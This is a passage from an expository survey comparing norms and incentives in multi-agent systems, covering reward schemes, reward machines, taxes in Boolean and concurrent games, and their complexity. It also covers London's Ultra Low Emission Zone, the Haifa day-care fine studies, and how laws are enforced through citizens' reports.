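A principal that cares only about behaviour may spend its whole budget on one agent. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore add two measures of social welfare. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the agents' mean payoffs, and egalitarian welfare is the payoff of the worst-off agent. The principal can require welfare to meet a chosen threshold in every equilibrium.

For example, suppose one of the grid robots uses 2 units of energy per move instead of 1. It then uses 4 units on a two-move trip and earns 3, so it averages −½ per move while the other averages ½. Utilitarian welfare is 0, even though one robot is running out of energy. Egalitarian welfare is −½. The bonus of 1 per arrival raises the weaker robot's average to 0, which is just enough to keep it going.

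Gutierrez and colleagues support the egalitarian measure by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", since the agents do not know in advance whom the scheme will favour. Adding either kind of welfare threshold does not change the problems' complexity classes.

### Why some safety properties need memory

A safety property requires that something bad never happen, so a single violation breaks it. Suppose the association wants neither courier ever to drive Dirty. Under the compensating scheme, courier A can drive Dirty on the first day and Clean from then on. The courier still averages 5, because a finite number of days at the start does not change the long-run mean payoff.

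In the courier game, no reward scheme that depends only on the current state can rule out every Dirty trip. If both couriers always drive Clean in some equilibrium, adding one unpunished Dirty trip on the first day changes neither the average payoffs nor the punishment values, so the new run is also an equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that their reward schemes cannot always guarantee safety properties. A scheme can still guarantee some of them, for example when the first violation locks the agent out of the states that carry rewards.

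The association can solve the problem by keeping a record and offering the compensating rewards only to couriers that have never driven Dirty. A courier with a clean record can always earn 5 a day, while one that has lost it earns at most 4 a day from then on. In every equilibrium, neither courier ever drives Dirty.

A reward machine can keep such a record. Najib and Perelli define it as a machine with a finite number of settings. Each round, it reads the state of the game, gives each agent a reward that depends on that state and the current setting, and moves to its next setting. The association's machine needs four settings, because each courier's record is either clean or not. An ordinary reward scheme is a reward machine with only one setting.

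### The delivery robot

Najib and Perelli illustrate the value of memory with one robot and four locations. The robot picks up goods at $t$ and delivers them to $m$, travelling through either $l$ or $r$. The principal gains 2 each time the robot visits $m$ and 1 each time it visits $l$. It prefers the robot to avoid $r$, which is under maintenance. The robot earns nothing anywhere, so every run is an equilibrium. In the worst equilibrium for the principal, the robot shuttles between $t$ and $r$ forever, and the principal gets 0.

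The principal can pay at most 1 per round, and Najib and Perelli subtract whatever it pays from its own payoff. If it paid 1 for every visit to $m$, the robot would make deliveries but might still travel through $r$. Each three-step trip would then bring the principal $2 - 1 = 1$, an average of ⅓. A machine that remembers the robot's last location can pay only when the robot reaches $m$ from $l$. The robot's best plan is then to repeat $t$, $l$, $m$, which gives the principal

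$$\frac{0 + 1 + 2 - 1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

With more memory, the principal can pay less often. If the machine pays 1 for every second delivery, the robot still has nothing better to do, and the principal averages ⅚. If it pays for every $n$th delivery, the principal gets

$$1 - \frac{1}{3n}.$$

This approaches 1 as $n$ grows but never reaches it. A machine that never gives a reward would leave the robot indifferent again, and the worst case would fall back to 0. A longer count always improves the principal's payoff, so no finite machine is best.

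The principal has to pay the robot something because the game has no second agent. With two agents, a principal can promise to pay one if the other deviates, and it owes nothing as long as neither does. The association can therefore avoid paying the couriers altogether. Suppose its machine pays nothing until one courier alone is the first to drive Dirty. From then on, it pays the other courier 5 for each day of driving Dirty.

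After such a violation, the other courier can secure at least 6 a day by driving Dirty, so any equilibrium must give it at least that much. That leaves the offender at most 1.5 a day. A courier can secure at least 3 a day by never being the first to drive Dirty, so neither would start alone. If both started on the same day, either would gain by waiting and collecting the reward. Both couriers therefore drive Clean from the first day in every equilibrium, and the association pays nothing. As in the provider example, collusion would defeat the scheme. If A drove Dirty once and B then drove Dirty every day while A drove Clean, they would earn 9 a day between them instead of 6.

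### Improving the principal's payoff

Payments reduce the principal's payoff, so the principal loses from a reward machine unless the behaviour it secures is worth at least as much as the payments. Suppose two Clean vans are worth 3 a day to the association. The compensating scheme costs 4 a day, so the association loses 1 a day. The scheme still succeeds by the standard of Gutierrez and colleagues, because it secures the wanted behaviour within the budget.

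"Budget" also means different things in the two models. Gutierrez and colleagues use it to limit the sum of all the rewards in the scheme, whereas Najib and Perelli use it to limit the total paid out in any one round. The compensating scheme needs a budget of 14 in the first sense and 5 in the second, because the most it pays in one day is 5, to a Clean courier with a Dirty rival.

Najib and Perelli define two improvement problems, in which the principal has a budget and a threshold $\Delta$. The weak problem is to decide whether some reward machine raises the principal's payoff in the best equilibrium by more than $\Delta$. The strong problem is the same, but for the worst equilibrium. In the delivery example with $\Delta = ½$, the answer to the strong problem is yes, because the machine that pays for deliveries through $l$ raises the worst case from 0 to ⅔. Since there may be no finite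 machine that achieves the best value, the procedures compute it to within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$.

To solve these problems, Najib and Perelli add the principal to the game as an extra player who chooses the payments in each round. Every reward machine corresponds to a strategy for this player. A binary search then narrows down the payoff the principal can get when the other agents are in equilibrium. Perelli's normative synthesis also adds a player, but that player switches commands off.

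Najib and Perelli place both problems in $\Delta_2^P$, the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time given instant answers to questions in NP. They also prove that the strong problem is NP-hard and the weak one is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as showing that an NP problem has no solution.

The procedure works for the weak problem, in which the principal searches for the best combination of machine and equilibrium. The published argument has a gap for the strong problem, because it uses the extra player's lowest payoff across all of that player's strategies, including wasteful ones. In the delivery example, the extra player could pay the robot 1 in every round while the robot shuttles between $t$ and $r$, which would give the principal −1. The procedure would then report that no improvement is possible, although a suitable machine exists. A correct procedure would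 have to find one machine that does well in all its equilibria, which may be harder than the published bound suggests.

### Comparing the difficulty of norms and incentives

Published results make incentives look far easier to design than norms.

| Method | What the agents want | What the principal wants | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms that can switch off some commands (Perelli) | Temporal logic goals | Temporal logic formula | 2EXPTIME-complete | in 3EXPTIME |
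| Reward schemes (Gutierrez and colleagues) | Mean payoff | Temporal logic formula | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Reward schemes (Gutierrez and colleagues) | Mean payoff | GR(1) formula | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Reward machines (Najib and Perelli) | Mean payoff | Mean payoff | in $\Delta_2^P$, coNP-hard | NP-hard, published bound $\Delta_2^P$ |

These figures do not show that incentives are easier, because the agents have different kinds of goals in the two settings. Checking whether some equilibrium satisfies a formula is 2EXPTIME-complete when agents have goals in Linear Temporal Logic, and PSPACE-complete when they maximise mean payoff. So most of the gap exists before the principal designs anything. Finding a reward scheme for a general temporal logic formula is no harder than the corresponding equilibrium check, and the same is true of finding Perelli's norms.

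Part of the gap comes from how the models measure a game's size. The papers on rewards count every state, as Bulling and Dastani do, whereas Perelli counts only variables.

A fairer comparison would use the same agents and the same description of the game for both methods. The procedure of Gutierrez and colleagues already allows this for simple bans. Suppose the agents maximise mean payoff and the principal can ban actions in particular states. The procedure can guess a list of bans instead of a reward scheme and then continue as before, because punishment values work the same way in the smaller game. Finding suitable bans is therefore no harder, in these classes, than finding suitable rewards. The comparison is less straightforward for agents with temporal logic goals, because they may refuse to trade their goals for money.

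## What taxes and rewards cannot change

The couriers in the reward schemes would give up any plan for enough money, so a principal with a large enough budget could always change their plans. But some agents have a goal they will not give up for any amount of money. *Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a person whose goal is to stay alive and who will choose survival whatever the tax. Engineers can also build such agents, for instance a robot that saves energy where it can but never if that would cause a collision.

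### Goals first, costs second

A Boolean game is a one-round game in which each agent controls some on-off variables. Each agent has a goal, written as a logical formula about the variables, and each setting of a variable has a cost. The principal can add a tax to any setting. An agent prefers every outcome that meets its goal to every outcome that does not, and it compares costs only between outcomes that are equal in this respect. Let $e_i$ be agent $i$'s expense (cost plus tax) and $\mu_i$ the expense of its most expensive choice. Its utility is

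$$u_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \mu_i - e_i & \text{if the outcome meets its goal,}\\ -e_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meeting the goal is always worth at least 1 and missing it at most 0.

Suppose courier A's overriding goal is to supply a village at the top of a steep road, which only the Dirty van can climb. A trip costs A 1 in the Dirty van and 2 in the Clean one. If the city taxes the Dirty van at 100, its expense $e_i$ rises to 101, which is also the highest expense A can face, $\mu_i$. The Dirty van is therefore worth $1 + 101 - 101 = 1$ to A, and the Clean van is worth −2, so A still chooses Dirty. A tax of a million leaves both values unchanged, because it raises $\mu_i$ and $e_i$ equally. Fines, and rewards for driving Clean, also fail because A values supplying the village above any sum of money.

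Taxes can still affect how such an agent reaches its goal. In one of Wooldridge and colleagues' examples, an agent can meet its goal with a free action or with one that costs 10, and a second agent's goal depends on the first agent taking the costly one. A tax of more than 10 on the free action makes the first agent switch, so both meet their goals, although the first agent bears the cost.

Taxes also work on an agent that cannot reach its goal, because all it can still do is minimise its expenses. If a landslide closed the road to the village, any tax above 1 would make courier A choose the Clean van.

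### Choosing among equilibria that already exist

To find the limits of taxation, Wooldridge and colleagues remove all costs and taxes from a game, so that agents care only about their goals. They prove that every equilibrium of a taxed game is also an equilibrium of this cost-free game. In an equilibrium of the taxed game, no agent that misses its goal could reach it by changing only its own choice, because it would make that change however high the cost or tax. Reaching a missed goal is the only reason to switch in the cost-free game, so no agent has a reason to switch there either.

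A principal can therefore use taxes only to select among the equilibria of the cost-free game. If couriers A and B have no overriding goals, all four combinations of vans are cost-free equilibria, and a tax can select the one in which both drive Clean. If A has to supply the village, only the two combinations in which A drives Dirty remain equilibria.

Weak implementation is possible exactly when some cost-free equilibrium has the desired property. The principal selects that equilibrium by taxing every choice that departs from it. No tax needs to be more than slightly above the highest cost that any agent could incur without taxes, so if taxes at this level fail, higher ones will too.

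Some cost-free games have no equilibrium to select. In the two-lamp game, for example, one agent wants the lamps to match and the other wants them to differ. Whichever agent has not got what it wants will switch its lamp, whatever the tax. A norm that disables one agent's "on" command, however, gives the game an equilibrium.

A tax on another agent can sometimes help. Wooldridge and colleagues describe a game that amounts to adding a third agent, which controls a curtain and has no goal of its own. When the curtain is closed, each lamp owner is also satisfied if its own lamp is on. Closing the curtain costs the third agent 1, so it leaves the curtain open until the principal imposes a tax of 10 on doing so. With the curtain closed and both lamps on, no agent would do better by changing its choice.

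### Equilibria that no tax can remove

Suppose the two robots that meet in a narrow street now have getting past each other as their overriding goal. They succeed if both keep right or both keep left. The city wants them to keep right and puts a heavy tax on keeping left. If both keep left anyway, neither will switch, because a robot that moved to the right alone would block the other and miss its goal. Wooldridge and colleagues use a game of this form to show that weak implementation can be possible where strong implementation is not.

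Promising money to a robot that keeps right while the other keeps left also fails here, because the robot would have to give up its goal to collect the money. A ban that makes keeping left impossible works. The failure of the reward is more surprising here than in the village, because the city is asking for something that suits both robots' goals.

In *Characterising the Manipulability of Boolean Games*, Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge (2017) call a cost-free equilibrium hard if it survives every tax and soft if some tax can remove it. Keeping left is a hard equilibrium for these robots. A principal who can remove either of two soft equilibria on its own may still be unable to remove both without creating something worse.

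This happens in one of their three-player games, which has one good equilibrium and two bad ones. Only player 1 can leave the first bad equilibrium without losing its goal, and only player 2 can leave the second. Both moves lead to the same new outcome. If taxes make both moves attractive, the new outcome becomes an equilibrium, because players can leave it without sacrificing a goal only by reversing one of those moves, which the taxes make unattractive. All three players like this new equilibrium less than either of the bad ones that the taxes removed.

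### When taxes can remove a whole set

*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, by Hyland and colleagues, extends the model to games that never end. Each agent has a goal in Linear Temporal Logic. Among runs that all achieve the goal, or all fail to, it prefers the one with the lowest average cost. A fixed tax depends only on the current state and the actions all the agents take there. A history-dependent tax is set by a machine like the reward machines, and can charge different amounts for the same actions at different times.

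In one illustration, two robots in an orchard have the single goal of never crashing. Since their actions have no cost, they might pick apples, wander about or stand still in equilibrium. The principal can set taxes so that picking apples and delivering them to a basket is the cheapest way to avoid a crash.

To find out which unwanted equilibria taxes can eliminate, Hyland and colleagues draw a diagram. Each point is a combination of strategies. An arrow leads from one point to another if a single agent can make the change by itself, the change alters the run, and the agent does not lose a goal that it was meeting. The principal then tries to make all the arrows profitable. Taxes can eliminate a given finite set of combinations exactly when there is a finite diagram with two properties:

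- An arrow leads away from every combination in the set.
- Every cycle of arrows involves at least two agents.

Taxes cannot make a cycle profitable if one agent makes every move in it. That agent would have to prefer each combination of strategies to the one before it, all the way back to the first, so it would have to prefer the first combination to itself. Small differences in strategy do not help, because the principal sees only actions and has to charge the same for any two strategies that produce the same run.

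With two agents, a cycle is possible. Suppose each robot in the narrow street can also drive slowly or fast. The city charges nothing when both keep right, and when both keep left it imposes these taxes:

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A slow** | A pays 1 | B pays 1 |
| **A fast** | B pays 1 | A pays 1 |

Whichever robot is paying the tax can avoid it by changing its speed, and the other robot then has to pay. So no combination in which both keep left is an equilibrium any more, and the robots keep right in every equilibrium that remains. If A were the only robot that could vary its speed, it would settle on whichever speed was cheaper, and keeping left would still be an equilibrium.

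The taxes in the table depend on both robots' speeds. If the city taxed each robot's speed separately, as in the 2013 model, each robot would choose its cheapest speed and both could stay on the left.

Removing an equilibrium in this way may not change which side the robots use. Robots that start on the left and adjust one at a time will keep changing speed forever but never switch sides, because a robot that moved to the right alone would still cause a blockage. If they can choose their speeds at random, there is an equilibrium on the left in which each drives fast half the time and neither can lower its expected tax. Hyland and colleagues leave random strategies out of their model. A ban on keeping left avoids both problems.

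Hyland and colleagues show that strong implementation is possible if and only if at least one cost-free equilibrium has the wanted property and taxes can eliminate all the cost-free equilibria that lack it. There are usually infinitely many of these, because a strategy can have a memory of any finite size. The diagram test therefore applies directly only if the agents' memory is limited.

### Taxes that need a memory

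Hyland and colleagues also give a game in which only a history-dependent tax achieves strong implementation. It has a starting state $s_0$, a good state $s_1$ and two bad states, $s_2$ and $s_3$. Two agents each want to visit $s_1$ or $s_2$ again and again. The principal wants them never to enter $s_2$ or $s_3$, which they can do by alternating between $s_0$ and $s_1$.

A fixed tax cannot guarantee that the agents never visit $s_2$, because they could visit it once and still meet their goals at the same average cost. Similarly, a reward scheme without memory cannot rule out a Dirty trip on the first day.

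A tax machine with a memory can respond to the first visit to a bad state by raising the tax in every later round. If $c_i^*$ is the most that a round could cost agent $i$ before taxes, the machine raises the agent's average cost to at least $c_i^* + 1$, which is more than its average cost in a run that avoids both bad states. In any run that enters a bad state, at least one agent could have kept the play out of both and still met its goal. That agent would gain by doing so, so the run is not an equilibrium.

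Incentive schemes that depend on history can achieve more than fixed ones even when agents have no goals they refuse to trade away. *Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) studies incentives that serve a collective objective such as social welfare, and also finds this advantage.

### Finding the taxes

When agents have temporal logic goals, incentives no longer look easier to design than norms. Hyland and colleagues show that weak implementation with taxes is then 2EXPTIME-complete, as is the corresponding problem for Perelli's norms that can disable only some commands. The method is to set taxes so that every action has the same total cost, which makes the game equivalent to one without costs, and then check whether any equilibrium of that game has the desired property. Fixed taxes are enough for this.

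Strong implementation is at least as hard. Hyland and colleagues conjecture that it is not in the same class, but they left the question open. One obstacle is that some equilibria of these games may need strategies with infinite memory. Another is that the principal may have to reason about an infinite diagram, and the tax machine may then need infinite memory too. For Perelli's norms, strong implementation is known to be in 3EXPTIME.

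One-round games show a similar gap. Wooldridge and colleagues placed weak and strong implementation in the same class, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Hyland (2026) finds an error in their result for strong implementation, and they have confirmed the error to him. He proves that the corresponding problem for rewards is complete for the third level, $\Sigma_3^P$. The problem of finding a norm set in Bulling and Dastani's model is also complete for that level.

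### The converse of the complementarity claim

Najib and Perelli argue that incentives are useful because a principal sometimes cannot enforce a norm. Conversely, a principal can sometimes remove an action that no incentive would stop an agent from choosing. If the city locks away courier A's Dirty van, A drives the Clean one, although no tax could have made it do so. Hyland and colleagues similarly contrast norms that disable actions with a principal who can only make some actions more attractive than others.

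Removing an action has this advantage, but not every norm does. If the city forbids the Dirty van and fines A for using it, A will pay the fine and still use the van to supply the village. A sanction does work if it undoes what the violation achieved. For example, the city could leave the van available but turn its goods back at the edge of the village. The Dirty van would then no longer serve A's goal, and a tax of more than 1 would be enough to make A choose the Clean one.

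Few companies would pursue a goal at any price, but a principal with limited power faces the same problem when a company values its goal at more than the principal can tax. If supplying the village is worth 1,000 to A and the city can collect at most 500, no tax the city can impose will stop A. The strength of A's motive may also be a reason to allow the van, because the ban works only by leaving the village without supplies.

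### What incentives need as well

A designer who uses taxes and rewards does not need to control which actions are available, but must still meet most of the other requirements for enforcing a norm.

The principal has to observe behaviour to tax or reward it. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) studies a principal who sees only some of the agents' variables and can base rewards only on those. The paper mentions a cleaner whose employer inspects the building now and then. A cleaner who wants to save effort will clean just before each inspection.

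Hyland's thesis shows that the outcomes a reward scheme cannot sustain are exactly those in which some agent could lower its costs through a change that the principal cannot see and that does not affect whether the agent meets its goal. For example, if a trade association can see which van a courier drives but not whether the van still has its filter, no reward for Clean vans will keep the filters in.

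Partial observation can also make rewards expensive. If a smoke sensor detects one Dirty trip in four, a fine of 4 is just enough to deter the couriers, and nobody pays it if both comply. If the association instead rewards each courier for every day without an alarm, a Dirty driver loses the reward only one time in four, so the reward must also be at least 4. The association then pays the two couriers a total of 8 a day, more than the 6 they earn between them.

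The association can pay much less if it can recognise Clean trips as well as Dirty ones. Suppose inspectors check one trip in four at random, and the association pays 4 to each driver they find in a Clean van. A courier that drives Clean can then expect to receive 1 a day on average, which again just offsets the gain from driving Dirty, but the association now pays an average of only 2 a day.

The principal usually has to know whom to charge or pay. A courier can escape a fine or an unpaid tax by registering under a new name, and it can collect a reward more than once by registering under several names. If the association pays 2 a day to every registered company that runs a Clean van, a courier may divide its deliveries among five companies and collect 10. The four-state tax machine is an exception. It charges both agents the same amount after a visit to a bad state, so the principal does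 not need to know who caused the visit. This works because one agent could always have prevented the visit alone. If both agents had needed to change their behaviour to prevent it, neither would have had a reason to change first.

A tax is as hard to collect as a fine, and it is also limited by what the agent can pay. A reward avoids both problems but requires money and a promise that the agents believe. If couriers think there is only a 50% chance that the association will pay, it has to offer twice as much. Unlike fines and taxes, rewards give couriers a reason to provide evidence of what they did, although couriers may also forge some.

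Finally, the principal needs to know what the agents value. Wooldridge and colleagues assume that the principal knows every agent's goal. To deter a courier from using a Dirty van, a tax has to exceed what the courier gains from it, and the city may not know how much that is. A ban takes Dirty vans off the road whatever the couriers want, although the city would still have to know their aims to predict what they will do instead.

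A principal can use incentives to learn what agents want. *Active Inference through Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing incentives that make an agent's behaviour reveal more about its intent. In simulations on a grid with random movement, the method inferred that intent more accurately and efficiently than observation without incentives. A city could similarly raise its tax step by step and note when each courier switches to the Clean van. If courier A still drives the Dirty van at the highest tax the city can collect, the city cannot tell whether A would switch at some higher tax or would never switch.

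## Combining norms with charges and fines

A tax changes behaviour only if agents have to pay it, so a principal who taxes old vehicles also needs a rule that drivers must pay and a penalty for those who don't. London's Ultra Low Emission Zone has both, so its incentive depends on a norm, even though Najib and Perelli cite the zone as a case where a norm may be unenforceable and only incentives are possible.

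### A charge on old vehicles

London's Ultra Low Emission Zone started in central London in April 2019, expanded to inner London in October 2021 and has covered the whole city since 29 August 2023. Nine million people live inside it. Petrol cars from 2006 onwards and diesel cars from September 2015 onwards generally meet its emissions standard. Driving a car, van or motorcycle that doesn't meet the standard costs £12.50 a day, except on Christmas Day.

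According to the Greater London Authority's *London-wide Ultra Low Emission Zone* (2025), the charge should discourage frequent trips in such vehicles but leave occasional visitors and infrequent drivers an alternative. Driving an old car in the zone on 250 days a year costs £3,125, which may be enough to justify replacing it. Someone who drives there on only ten days pays £125 and will probably keep the car. The city doesn't need to know in advance how often each person will drive.

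The city also rewarded people for scrapping vehicles that did not meet the standard, paying them grants between January 2023 and September 2024. The grants first went to disabled or low-income Londoners, and to sole traders, very small businesses and charities. Later, any Londoner with an eligible car could apply. A grant can help where a charge alone would not, because a courier who can't afford a newer van has to keep paying the charge, however much a replacement would save.

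### The duty to pay

About 3,900 cameras read number plates across the zone, and Transport for London checks the plates against national vehicle records. Drivers have until midnight on the third day after a journey to pay the charge, according to Transport for London's *Paying the ULEZ charge*. Those who miss the deadline risk a £180 penalty, reduced to £90 if they pay within 14 days.

The city therefore permits driving an old vehicle for a £12.50 charge but forbids leaving the charge unpaid, with a penalty of £180. In Cooter's terms, the charge is a price and the penalty is a sanction.

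The deterrence condition applies to the duty to pay. A driver who evades the charge saves £12.50, so a penalty of £180 deters evasion if the city catches at least 7% of unpaid trips. The penalty is £90 for drivers who would pay within 14 days, so the city has to catch about 14% of their unpaid trips to deter them.

The same condition limits how high the city can usefully set the charge. Let $t$ be the charge, $f$ the penalty and $p$ the probability of detection. A driver who cares only about money chooses the cheaper of paying and evading, so a trip costs

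$$\min(t,\; pf).$$

If the cameras catch half of unpaid trips and drivers pay £90 when caught, evasion costs £45 per trip on average. Raising the charge to £40 would deter more trips. At £60, drivers would stop paying the charge, and a trip would cost them an average of £45 instead. A charge that high would work only with more cameras or a higher penalty. Rewards don't have this limit, because agents don't try to avoid them.

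Most drivers who owe the charge do pay it. Transport for London's *Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) Key Fact Sheet* gives these daily averages for June 2024:

| Vehicles below the standard | Daily average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driver paid the charge | 42,555 | 53.6% |
| Driver received a penalty notice | 6,004 | 7.6% |
| Not chargeable | 30,815 | 38.8% |

Excluding the last group, 88% of drivers paid. That group includes exempt vehicles, such as those of some disabled people, and vehicles on a diversion route. It also includes vehicles that the authority lacked the data to act against, so the table cannot give a true rate of evasion. Transport for London's fact sheet for the next quarter shows that by September 2024, payments had fallen to 35,363 a day and penalty notices to 5,423.

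People don't always pay penalty notices. Persistent evaders owe 94% of the outstanding debt from notices issued in the UK, according to Fleet.ie's *Transport for London clamps down on Penalty Charge Notices*. The authority can send bailiffs after them. Transport for London recovered about £16.5 million and seized more than 530 vehicles in the first half of 2025 (Transport for London, 2025). Seizure comes close to regimentation, since the owner can no longer drive the vehicle.

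The zone raised £123 million from daily charges and £57 million from fines in 2025, according to What Car?'s *Drivers fleeced for £250 million in low-emission zone fees*. Fines therefore made up nearly a third of the total. The charge is £12.50, so drivers paid it about 27,000 times a day, well below the figure for September 2024.

### What the zone achieved

In February 2017, when the city confirmed a forerunner of the charge, 39% of the vehicles on London's roads met the standard. The share rose to 91.6% in June 2023, just before the last expansion, and to 96.7% in September 2024. It reached 97.3% in September 2025, according to Transport for London's *Travel in London 2025* (2025). The share rose most among vans, from 12% in 2017 to 90.7% in September 2024.

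Part of this rise would have happened anyway, because owners replace old vehicles. The Greater London Authority estimates that outer London's vehicles are three to four years ahead of the national fleet, which suggests that the zone brought forward changes that would have come by about 2028. Ordinary replacement cannot easily explain how quickly the number of vehicles below the standard fell around the last expansion, from 170,000 detected by cameras on an average day in June 2023 to 93,000 in September. Some drivers, though, may have kept their old cars and stayed out of the zone.

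The zone's main purpose is to reduce nitrogen dioxide, a toxic gas that aggravates asthma. The table shows average roadside levels in micrograms per cubic metre. The 2024 figures cover January to September.

| Area | Measured, 2016 | Measured, 2024 | Estimate for 2024 without the zone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central London | 93 | 32 | 70 | −54% |
| Inner London | 58 | 25 | 35 | −29% |
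| Outer London | 45 | 23 | 30 | −24% |
| All London | 53 | 24 | 34 | −27% |

To estimate what pollution in outer London would have been without the zone's last expansion, analysts used monitoring sites between 5 and 40 kilometres outside London, where the weather is similar but drivers pay no charge. They assumed that outer London would have followed the trend at those sites. A year after the expansion, roadside pollution in outer London was 4.8% below that estimate. For the earlier phases in central and inner London, the analysts used outer London as the comparison.

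If the zone also affects the comparison area, it will look less effective than it is. Many people who live just outside London drive into it, and the analysts estimate that all phases together lowered roadside levels within 5 kilometres of the boundary by 14%. They therefore excluded this strip from the comparison area, but drivers further out may also have replaced their vehicles. The method may also make the zone look more effective than it is, by attributing to it some of the effect of other policies, such as the cleaner buses and taxis London was introducing at the same time.

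Ma, Graham and Stettler (2021), in *Has the ultra low emission zone in London improved air quality?*, examined the weeks around the launch in April 2019 and found a much smaller effect, with nitrogen dioxide falling by less than 3%. Both results can be right. Many owners replaced their vehicles before the launch, and a study of the launch itself misses those changes. The official estimate counts changes from 2017 onwards, but this longer period makes it more likely to include the effects of other causes.

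The Greater London Authority and Transport for London did most of the official analysis themselves, with six outside experts advising on the methods and reviewing the results. According to Auto Express, Keith Prince, the Conservative transport spokesperson in the London Assembly, dismissed the report as based on possibilities and assumptions. The estimate does depend on an assumption about what London would have been like without the zone, as any estimate of the zone's effect would, but the measured levels don't. According to the government's assessment, London met the UK's legal limit for nitrogen dioxide, an annual average of 40 micrograms per cubic metre, for the first time in 2024. The World Health Organization recommends no more than 10.

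### Could London have banned old vehicles?

London could not realistically have made it impossible to drive an old vehicle across 1,500 square kilometres of open roads. So Najib and Perelli's example is valid if a norm has to disable actions, as it does in their paper.

A ban backed by fines would have been feasible, though. The cameras that identify vehicles for the charge could also identify them for a fine, and the city already has procedures for collecting penalties. Berlin has required a green emissions sticker for vehicles in its centre since 2010 and fines drivers who enter without one.

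London uses requirements for other vehicles. Since January 2018, it has licensed new taxis only if they can run without exhaust emissions, and by September 2025, 64% of its taxis could. Lorries over 12 tonnes need either good direct visibility from the cab or extra safety equipment to operate in the city. Taxis are easier to regulate than private cars because a taxi driver needs a licence from the same authority that sets the rule.

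The Greater London Authority says it uses a charge to leave infrequent drivers an alternative. For example, someone who gains £30 from a rare trip in an old car will pay £12.50 and go. Under a ban with an expected fine of £90, the same person would stay at home, although one trip adds little pollution.

Politics may have ruled out a ban even where cameras could have enforced it. YouGov's *What do Londoners think about ULEZ in 2026?* (2026) found that Londoners support the zone in the central area where drivers also pay a congestion charge, but not across all of Greater London. A ban is stricter and would probably have met more resistance. If a rule must survive the next election to count as "enforceable", Najib and Perelli's description of London is more plausible, but the obstacle would then be a lack of public consent rather than the city's inability to detect and punish violations.

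The city doesn't treat the £12.50 purely as a price either. Transport for London's *TfL steps up enforcement against persistent ULEZ penalty charge evaders* states that TfL wants all cars to be compliant and did not design the scheme to raise revenue. A principal that had set a price equal to the harm of each trip would have no reason to prefer that drivers switch to compliant cars rather than pay.

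### A fine that made parents later

Charging people can also weaken a norm that they already follow. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay after closing time. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four served as a control group.

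After the six centres introduced the fine, lateness rose and settled at almost twice its earlier rate. It did not fall when they dropped the fine twelve weeks later. Lateness hardly changed in the control group.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. In the deterrence condition with a psychological penalty, $pf + c \ge g$, the fine raised $f$ but lowered $c$. Suppose being late is worth 12 shekels to a parent, and the guilt is as bad as losing 15. Without a fine, the parent arrives on time. If a fine of 10 removes the guilt, the parent pays it and comes late. When the centre drops the fine, the guilt doesn't return, so nothing deters the parent from being late. A fine above 12 would have worked even without guilt, so on this account a small fine can be worse than a large one or none.

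Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine changed how parents expected the centres to respond to lateness. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that a centre would eventually refuse to keep their child. A fine of 10 shekels would have led them to expect a mild response, even after the fine ended. Selfish parents who felt no guilt would react in the same way, so the study doesn't prove that the fine displaced a social norm.

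The same researchers replicated the result in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), with some design changes suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. They again used ten centres and fined late parents 10 shekels in six of them. Lateness rose in the fined centres and stayed constant in the others. It rose further in the fined centres after the fine ended, whereas the further rise in the first study was not statistically significant.

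The follow-up also recorded lateness by family, and families who were often late before the fine increased their lateness most. This fits the idea of a purchase, because the people who most value extra time would buy the most of it, but it also fits the other explanation. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that their standard statistical tests are not entirely correct for their data. Both studies included only ten centres and tested only one size of fine.

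In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues set out to replicate the effect with online survey experiments. Surveys make it easier to control conditions and ask about motives, but participants only say what they would do, and their answers don't make a real teacher wait.

Payments sometimes increase compliance, as incentives did in the traffic-light experiments of Gächter and colleagues. London's charge was also followed by a rapid fall in old vehicles. For regular drivers, the charge was much larger than the day-care fine. Drivers may also have felt little guilt about their old vehicles, in which case the charge had less guilt to displace.

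A principal who adds a fine to a working norm therefore needs to know how much people already comply. If the fine is meant as a penalty, the principal can make that clear, for example by raising it with each repeated violation. A parent who wants to buy an extra half hour every day would then face rising fines, while a parent who is only occasionally late would not.

### Laws that nobody reports

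A new law can also weaken its own enforcement. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) models a society in which detection depends partly on private citizens. Each agent chooses how much to engage in a harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meets a random partner. Agents lose when their behaviour differs from their partner's, and everyone suffers from the harm others cause. A law sets an upper limit on the behaviour. An agent caught above the limit pays a fine and must reduce the behaviour to the limit.

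Law-abiding agents have a reason to report a partner who breaks the law, because the partner then has to behave more like them and does less harm. These reporters need no payment, unlike the monitors on the website with norms against bad posts. But if a law is so strict that most agents break it, few law-abiding agents are left to report anyone. Breaking the law becomes safer, so even more agents do it. Lawbreakers also have less reason to hold back, since they expect to deal mostly with each other.

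A simplified version with many couriers shows how a strict limit can backfire. The couriers' preferred soot emissions are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a courier gains 1 for every unit it emits above the legal limit. Each lawbreaker meets one other courier at random and is reported if that courier obeys the law, so the probability of being reported equals the share of couriers who comply. The fine is 6.

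75% of couriers comply when the limit is 3. The expected fine is then 4.5, which deters every courier who wants to emit 7.5 or less. When the limit is 1, only 25% comply and the expected fine is 1.5.

| Limit | Share complying | Average emissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.00 |
| 5 | 100% | 3.75 |
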